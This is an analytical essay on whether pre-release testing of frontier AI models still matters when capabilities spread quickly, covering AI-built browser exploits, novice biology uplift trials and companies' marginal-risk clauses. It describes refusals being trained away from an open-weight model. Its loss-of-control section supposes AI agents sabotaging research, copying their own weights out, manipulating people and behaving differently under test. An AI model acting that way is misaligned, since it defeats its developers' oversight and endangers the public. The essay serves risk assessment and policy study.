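In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to attack that version. The model compromised all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page, with no click or download. Z.ai had released the model in August, so the model cannot have learned these fixes in training.

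Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing once the preparation was complete, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of that preparation. The researchers spent about as much on Chrome as on Firefox. GLM-5.3 failed on Chrome, although better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

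Project Glasswing repairs flaws but also helps attackers, because each flaw its members repair in open-source code produces a public fix that attackers can study. Keeping source code private offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from finished Windows updates to the flaws they fix, and Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at this. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attack that takes 12 hours to build can still arrive before the update does.

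A public version of this race took place in October over PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had audited it with the help of OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and the maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

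By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Website owners may have installed the fixes quickly enough, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. AI models helped find the flaws, but the owners of millions of websites still had to install the fixes.

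### What did the months gain?

Defenders had about 20 weeks between the start of Project Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, close to the five months in the worked example. Their lead was shorter for spotting simple website flaws, which GLM-5.2 could do in June, and longer for the most advanced attacks, where GLM-5.3 still seemed to be behind Mythos Preview in October.

Firefox is the best example of what defenders achieved in that time, though the results were mixed. Mozilla had early access and removed 271 flaws that attackers might have used. GLM-5.3 still broke into every version that Epoch AI tested in the autumn. For the most recent versions it needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Either the earlier searches had missed this flaw or somebody had introduced it since. An attacker needs only one working route,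 so the number of flaws removed is a poor measure of how much safer a browser has become. Removing them may still have made an attack slower or more expensive to build.

Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start before malicious hackers had similar models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it justifies the company's decision in April. Anthropic also sells guarded models, so it benefits from the finding that a cheap Chinese competitor lacks meaningful safeguards. It supported the development of ExploitBench, the test that several of the other evaluators used. But Anthropic is not the only source for the main claim about GLM-5.3's abilities. Z.ai was the first to say that the model was unusually good at attacks, and CAISI, the Japanese institute, Irregular and Epoch AI all found the same. Irregular and Epoch AI also encountered no refusals, which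 is consistent with Anthropic's low opinion of the safeguards.

The dates of the head start are right, but whether it prevented much harm is a separate question. Anthropic both warned the world and withheld the model, and either could have reduced harm. The warning seems to have had an effect apart from the withholding. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many organisations outside the project to check their code with models that anyone could already use. If Anthropic had published its test results and released the model at the same time, some of those organisations would presumably have acted anyway.

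Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April. Publishing the weights would have made the model available to any criminal at once. Anthropic does not normally publish its weights, so a release through its own service was the more realistic alternative. That would have given small software projects and hospitals the same tool as Google and Microsoft, but it would also have given it to anyone able to get past the safeguards. In May Anthropic thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. By June it had put Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on general sale.

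The closest comparison is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5, but that model was also a guarded service, so its launch cannot show what open weights would have done. The Japanese institute cites a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on a cloud system they had hijacked. Criminals do use such models, then, but one case cannot show how many attacks the delay prevented. It would help to know how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unpatched on people's machines when GLM-5.3's weights came out, but Anthropic's figures are from May, three months earlier.

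## Does the answer depend on the kind of danger?

The best evidence on what a delay achieves comes from hacking, where defenders spent the months between Project Glasswing and GLM-5.3 fixing software. A delay of the same length might help much less against other dangers. Making a vaccine takes longer than writing a patch, and a model could escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Someone who is certain that capabilities will spread might therefore judge the value of testing differently depending on the danger.

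### Cyberattack

Software defenders can often use the attackers' tools on their own systems first. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into other software to see what breaks. Anyone could download fuzzers, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. But defenders had the same tools and better access to the systems they were testing, and fuzzers became a core part of defence.

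Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the internet's much rougher early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the arrival of AI hacking tools to go smoothly either, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

The comparison with fuzzers is limited because a fuzzer only finds a fault, and someone usually still has to work out how to turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview could do both. The history of fuzzers is therefore good evidence that defenders can cope when flaws become easy to find, but weaker evidence that they can cope when attacks become easy to develop.

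A few months' warning matters in hacking partly because fixes last. Once a hospital has installed a patch, criminals cannot use that flaw against it, even if many of them later download a capable model. Early warning can therefore prevent some attacks altogether, even if the capability is certain to spread.

Organisations that cannot patch their systems gain less from a warning. If a machine's manufacturer has gone out of business, there may never be a patch. A warning then helps only if someone uses the time it gives them to replace the equipment, disconnect it or put another barrier in front of it. That can take years, and attackers will have their own models by then.

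If spread is certain, a developer should also respond differently to a worrying test result. The programmer antirez argued in July 2026 that open-source maintainers outside the restricted access programmes miss flaws they could find with access. Meanwhile, people with a motive will be able to use frontier hacking models or train open-weight models to hack. If defenders' head start lasts only a few months, those left out of the programme lose most of it. A developer that finds dangerous hacking skills in its model therefore has reason both to get the model to many trustworthy defenders quickly and to keep it from everyone else.

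None of this is a reason to skip testing. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose heavy restrictions on what AI companies can release, but they consider voluntary evaluations before release fairly mild. They write that such evaluations, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

### Biological attack

Dario Amodei doubts that defenders would do as well in biology. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he worries that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He thinks defence would take several years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines.

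If he is right, a five-month lag covers only a small part of the time defenders need, and most of the harm would happen anyway, as in the worked example with a 36-month defence. A pandemic virus also spreads by itself, so a single successful attacker could do enormous damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker needs more than information. Making a biological weapon also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Governments can make these harder to obtain now by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the checks. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, and they don't have to wait for a vaccine.

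The two sides disagree about how easily an attacker could get the materials, and neither offers much evidence on that. They also disagree about how much practical skill a model can replace. The second disagreement may be partly about timing, because Amodei describes models that might exist soon, while Kapoor and Narayanan describe obstacles that exist today. Both could be right if the obstacles are real but shrinking. Amodei says rigorous pre-release testing should settle such questions, and researchers have now run several trials on the question of skill.

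### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

The largest public trial of hands-on work ran between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

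Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

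Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a more than twofold benefit. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion, the outcome that matters most.

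The models' help made little measurable difference to beginners in the lab, which was a surprise because the models had done so well on written tests. According to METR (2026), which was involved in the trial, OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices, ten of whom came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did longer tasks that required programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which contrasts this result with the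 laboratory trial. The samples are small, but the UK AI Security Institute also found a large effect when it asked novices to write a laboratory protocol.

Planning an attack requires different skills, including choosing a method and avoiding the police. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran on a model before its release. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group had the model from the start, another had only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

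The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only in the radiological plans. The results informed decisions about safeguards and release. A company that had tested only one of the four kinds of weapon could have misjudged the other three.

Earlier evidence on biological planning was also reassuring. Gupta and colleagues describe a study by the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with models from the summer of 2023 and some without. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

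### Was the obstacle practical skill or bad advice?

A reanalysis published in November 2026 makes it less certain that biology depends on skills nobody can learn from text, which many people thought the laboratory trial had confirmed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

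They focused on a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a set and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they often used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%.

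Much of the failure therefore happened before the hands-on work began, and wrong advice from the models contributed to it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They also answer vague or badly worded questions better, which matters because novices ask many of them. The 41% may still overstate the participants' practical skill, since people who chose the right pieces were probably more careful than average. But the trial no longer supports a confident claim that a lack of practical skill alone stopped the novices.

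SecureBio has also questioned how high the skill barrier is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate routine laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol correctly takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

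The trial gives some reason to doubt that these skills are so easy to learn. Its participants had eight weeks, free use of a laboratory and unlimited attempts, and 144 of the 153 still didn't complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to get the equipment and avoid attention. But an attacker could practise for much longer than eight weeks and would have better models than the participants had.

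Even the newer models make plenty of mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on designing complete procedures for molecular cloning, a technique for copying and combining DNA. The strongest system it tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required developing a protocol. With ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. An experienced biologist could pick out a design that works, but a novice might not be able to tell it from the failed ones. The failures were often near misses in which the model left out a check that a biologist would routinely make. Developers may be able to fix such errors fairly soon.

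Trials with novices could also miss the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are fewer such people, but they are already much closer to being able to cause harm.

For now, the evidence on novices supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Models help a lot with biology on a computer, but nobody has shown that they help beginners much in the laboratory. However, the main laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and a reanalysis of it suggests that the next trial could find a larger effect. This evidence has little bearing on Amodei's other claim, that defence would take years.

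If capabilities are certain to spread, a few months' delay gives little protection against biological attack, but trials of this kind are still valuable. Governments can use them to estimate how long the practical obstacles are likely to last, and so how urgently they need to screen DNA orders and prepare treatments. The forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. The effect measured in the 2025 trial was well below fivefold. A government that knew of a fivefold result would have good reason to spend more on defence, even if it couldn't stop the model from spreading.

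Laboratory trials are hard to fit into the time available before a release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, while the American framework gives officials up to 30 days with a model. Testers on that timetable have to rely on written questions and planning exercises, and the 2025 trial showed that written tests can be poor predictors of what happens in a laboratory. Testers could instead run long trials on a separate schedule, using models already on sale behind safeguards. The results would come too late to inform the decision to release the closed model, but perhaps in time to warn governments before open-weight models catch up.

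### Loss of control before release

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend and the developer cannot stop or correct it. It can happen without a malicious user or a public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies and evaluators focused too much on tests just before release, which come too late for this danger.

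Car makers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who buy and use them. Testing AI models at the same stage makes sense if most of the harm comes from customers using them. But a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves might steal the weights, or an employee might secretly misuse the model. AI agents might also sabotage the company's research, copy their own weights to outside computers or manipulate people into helping them. Some of this could happen even during training, so a test just before release would come too late to prevent it.

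METR compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strict security from the people doing the work long before anyone has a finished product. At a minimum, METR wants AI developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use it widely. It also wants them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid developing models that their precautions cannot handle.

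In July 2026, an internal OpenAI evaluation that included an unreleased model led to a security incident at Hugging Face, as Tarre reports in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (2026).

Testing a model for dangerous skills can evidently be dangerous itself. A developer that tests earlier also needs to have security and monitoring in place earlier, so that the model is well contained the first time anyone asks it to do something harmful.

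METR argues that developers test their models too late. It also considers tests before public release probably necessary, because they can prevent many of the harms that outside users would cause. People who think pre-release testing is pointless could use METR's title as a slogan, but their argument is nearly the opposite, that a developer gains little by testing because others will soon have the same capability.

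Even if a capability is certain to spread, that hardly affects this part of the case for testing. If a developer's own model is about to copy itself out of the company's systems, it makes no difference that a rival will have a similar model in four months. The capability is dangerous at the first company that has it, as soon as its staff start using it.

A developer that tests carefully reduces the danger of losing control of a model even when other developers have the same capability and are careless, but it cannot reduce the danger very far alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer tests carefully and cuts its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 35%. If all five do the same, it falls to about 5%.

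Early tests will miss some failures, as OpenAI's did with its model for long tasks. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Testing before internal use therefore works best as a first check, followed by use among a small group and close monitoring. METR recommends something similar and adds that outside experts should scrutinise the precautions, since the public bears some of the risk without knowing the model exists.

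Governments mostly do not yet oversee how developers use their own models internally. The American order of June 2026 gives officials 30 days of access to a model before it goes to outside partners. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using it for months.

### Are open-weight models the less urgent problem?

If loss of control is most likely with the most capable models, it should appear first at the companies that keep their weights private. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* uses this to argue that the threat of a takeover by open-weight AI is limited. According to the essay, the best closed models are about six months ahead. If these models are safe, they can spend those months warning people about the dangers of the coming open models and helping to prepare a defence. The essay predicts that defenders will have the advantage even after that.

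The argument depends on the closed models being safe, but the essay says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers would need good tests to know whether they could trust a closed model with the defence. The six months may also be optimistic, since Raschka measured a lag of only three months on general ability in December 2026.

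Misaligned weights can also spread. Amodei points out that open-weight models may have serious alignment problems, and their developers cannot switch off the copies. By the time anyone notices that such a model deceives people, thousands of copies may be running on computers whose owners don't know about the problem, and some owners will take no precautions. Theft of a model's weights would have a similar effect, as would a model copying itself without its developer's approval.

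The first view seems right that testing inside frontier developers should have priority, because a new and dangerous kind of behaviour will probably appear there before it appears in a downloadable model. But that doesn't mean open-weight models need less testing for alignment, because a safe closed model would not repair faulty copies that people had already downloaded.

If AI capabilities are certain to spread, the case for testing open-weight models weakens somewhat, because withholding one more badly aligned model may change little when several of the same strength are already public. The case for testing a new frontier model weakens much less, because there is no equivalent to download yet.

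The table compares the three dangers on the assumption that the capability will certainly spread within months.

| Danger | Where it first arises | Time defence needs | How far certain spread weakens the case for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | With users who get past a closed model's safeguards, or who download an open-weight model | Weeks for well-run software; years for old or poorly funded systems | Partly: early repairs still prevent attacks, but many systems won't be ready in time |
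| Biological attack | With people who have a capable model, materials and enough laboratory skill | Several years for vaccines, in Amodei's estimate; possibly less for screening DNA orders | A lot for tests meant to buy time; much less for trials that show governments how urgent defence is |
| Loss of control | Inside the first developer, during training or internal use | Unknown; precautions must be ready before internal use | Hardly at all for a new frontier model; more for an open-weight model with public equivalents |

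## Should a model be judged against what is already available?

If several public models already have a dangerous skill, withholding one more may protect nobody. Many researchers and companies therefore look at a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. Absolute risk is the total, including the risk that was already there.

When capabilities spread quickly, a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what is already available, can be much lower than its absolute risk. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen has a high marginal risk if it is the first to do so, but perhaps a very low one if it is the tenth, even though the pathogen is just as deadly.

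### Where the standard comes from

Other industries used marginal risk first. European transport regulators, for example, require that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. In AI, the usual reference is the framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed for open-weight models. It has six steps:

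1. Name the threat, and say who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One study had shown that open-weight models could give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. The six studies had not shown an added risk, though this did not prove them wrong.

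The framework can also show that a model makes an old problem much worse. People had used Photoshop for years to make fake sexual images of others without their consent. Open-weight image generators, some of which could run on a phone, made this much easier for people with no special skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. They judged it low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too.

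That second judgement assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. After Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, that assumption looks much less plausible than it did in 2024. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly, which is one reason to write down its assumptions.

The basic logic is still sound. In the earlier worked example, defenders needed eight months to protect themselves, and each month of unchecked misuse caused one unit of harm. If an unguarded model with the same capability is already public, attackers do eight units of harm whether or not another developer publishes its own. Withholding the second model prevents none of this harm and deprives researchers and small companies of its use. Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because anyone can give two models the same test, while nobody has a good estimate of the probability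 that a given model will contribute to a catastrophe.

### How companies build spread into their safety rules

By October 2025, 13 AI developers had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, found that at least six of the 13 referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. This is unusual, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

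OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. OpenAI normally requires strong safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and stricter ones at a level called "Critical". If a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It sets itself several conditions. It must:

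- rigorously confirm what the rival has done;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework split safety experts, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay "more protective" than a rival's is easy to meet when the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of misuse and the rival's stop 10%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 20% and still meet the condition. The real protection would have to come from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

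Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. By 2025 the policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

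If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, the policy requires it to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

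Considering what competitors are doing can give a company more obligations as well as fewer, and some of Anthropic's clauses about competitors make its rules stricter. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too.

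Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the comparison to misuse. To decide whether a release's remaining risk is acceptable, the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". For models that could automate AI research, the company may consider rivals when deciding how well to protect the weights from theft, but it does not list them among the considerations for other safeguards, such as monitoring. This omission seems right, because a criminal can switch to a rival's poorly protected model, but that model's existence does not make Google's own model safer inside Google.

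Meta's 2025 framework went furthest, placing a model at its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means two equally dangerous models could both stay below the threshold, since the catastrophe would still happen if only one of them were absent. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. The worker would have fallen ill even if any one mine had not been involved, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced an updated and more rigorous framework in April 2026, which covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control.

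The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, has separate commitments on safety and on security. Williams and colleagues conclude that the code appears to let developers compare their models with open-weight models when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft. This is easy to defend, because no one needs to steal a model if they can download a comparable one. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures such as refusals and monitoring.

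There is little sign that companies have used these clauses to weaken their protections. Williams and colleagues cite no such case. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation that motivated its policy change, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause. Google DeepMind treats the comparison as one consideration among several, so outsiders would struggle to tell how much it affected a particular release.

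### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Marginal risk has already influenced at least one major release. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed publishing the weights of gpt-oss to do more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests, but that is a poor measure of risk when anyone can remove the refusals.

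They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser and data that included deliberately faulty laboratory protocols to correct, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

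In biology, the researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often only slightly. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

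The hacking results were less worrying. Extra training barely helped gpt-oss, which stayed below o3. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They used only o3 for comparison here, so the results show that gpt-oss was weak at hacking, but not what it added to existing open-weight models.

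Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI did not need to use its clause about careless rivals, because even the altered model was below the High threshold.

The researchers gave the hostile training only to gpt-oss, which made it hard to compare with its rivals. The other open-weight models could probably have done better with the same training, so the researchers may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they had fairly small sets of training data and simple software tools, and a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. Their tests also mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Even if two models score equally, one may be more dangerous because it is easier to run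 or alter.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's approach seemingly sensible but object that it depended on a shifting standard and the company's internal rules, with no external oversight. After the release, hundreds of versions of the model appeared with refusals removed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

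OpenAI's study is still a much better basis for a release than a count of refusals. OpenAI examined what a hostile user could do with the weights and gave enough detail for outsiders to challenge its findings. The study also counters the view that the spread of AI capabilities makes testing pointless, because OpenAI could claim that gpt-oss added little only because it had tested that model and several others.

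### Five small steps

Suppose each new open-weight model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it, and everyone considers 10% a minor increase. The table starts at a danger level of 100 on an invented scale.

| Release | Danger | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
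| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Together the developers have added 61%, even though each can truthfully say that its own model changed little. With monthly releases from competing companies, that increase would take five months. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels without any clear jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

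Measurement error makes this worse. Some margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several percentage points wide. If a model scores 50 on such a test and its successor scores 55, a developer might reasonably report no clear difference. After five such reports in a row, the newest model could score much higher than the first.

The baseline for open-weight models also never falls, because nobody can recall published weights. If a company wrongly judges that a model adds little and publishes it, that model becomes part of what is "already available" when the next company decides whether to publish.

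Something like this may be happening in hacking. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. The scores are not comparable because the tests differ, but open-weight models have clearly become much better at hacking. A developer could now argue, perhaps correctly, that a model slightly stronger than GLM-5.3 poses little marginal risk, even though few people in 2025 would have thought it safe to publish.

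Supporters of the standard can reply that danger depends on defences as well as on models, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included defences in their framework. If better defences reduce the harm by 5% between releases, the five steps raise it by about 25% instead of 61%. If defences reduce it by slightly more than 9% each time, the steps don't raise it at all. So small increases aren't always a problem. But a developer who makes this argument needs evidence that defences are keeping up, and many of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found were still unpatched weeks after Anthropic reported them.

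### When a rival's model is not a good excuse

Companies that reduce their safeguards because a rival has weak ones assume that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues point out that, for misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Criminals may also use the best-known product even if a less famous one would help them more.

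The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot with weak protections gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million. If a small company has a million users, its chatbot harms about one of them. If a company with 100 million users copies those weak protections, its chatbot harms about 100. The small company's model was already available, but most people were not using it. The chance of losing control of a model also grows with each company that takes the risk, as the earlier example of five developers showed.

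If every company may follow the least careful one, a single defector can lower standards across the industry, and companies worried about losing customers have an obvious reason to find one. A written rule that allows this is more serious than the excuse that "someone else will" do it, because it makes the excuse company policy before anyone has needed it.

### Available now, or expected soon?

A developer that expects a rival to publish a model next month may want to compare its own model with that one. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed this by covering a rival "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework covers a rival that might "develop or release" a dangerous system, but OpenAI's public summary of the clause mentioned only release.

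The choice of baseline greatly affects the estimated value of delay. In the worked example, an open-weight equivalent appeared after five months, and safeguards that stopped 90% of misuse prevented 4.5 units of harm before then. A developer that treats the expected model as if it were already public counts the whole benefit of waiting as zero.

Forecasts can also be wrong. Suppose a developer has warned defenders, who need eight months to prepare, and attackers with an unguarded model would do one unit of harm a month until then. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish an unguarded equivalent in five months, and a 20% chance that none will appear before defenders are ready. If the developer publishes its own unguarded weights today, attackers do eight units of harm. If it withholds the model entirely, there is an 80% chance of three units and a 20% chance of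 none, or 2.4 on average. Publishing therefore adds 5.6 units. The forecast is a reason to lower the estimate of marginal risk from 8 units to 5.6, but not to treat it as close to zero.

A sensible rule would count a model as available only once people can get it, and would treat expected models as a matter of timing. Even someone certain that a capability will spread should accept this rule, because in the same example, complete certainty about the rival lowers the figure only to five units.

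### Who checks the comparison?

To justify weaker safeguards, a company has to show that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's protections are worse, and that copying those protections would make little difference. Each of these is hard to establish from outside, and developers struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

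Open-weight rivals are easier to assess because anyone can download and test them. A small technical error can still ruin the result, as in the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3. A closed rival may have monitoring that outsiders never see, so a company can easily underestimate how careful its rival is, and the company has a commercial reason to do so.

At present the companies mostly check themselves. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework improves on its predecessor but still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Anthropic's requirement for two approvals is stricter, though both come from within its own governance. An outside tester with access to several companies' unreleased models would be in a better position to judge. The American testing centre has such access but no longer publishes its research.

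*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports comparing models with existing ones and reports that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm the model will eventually cause, because people keep modifying it.

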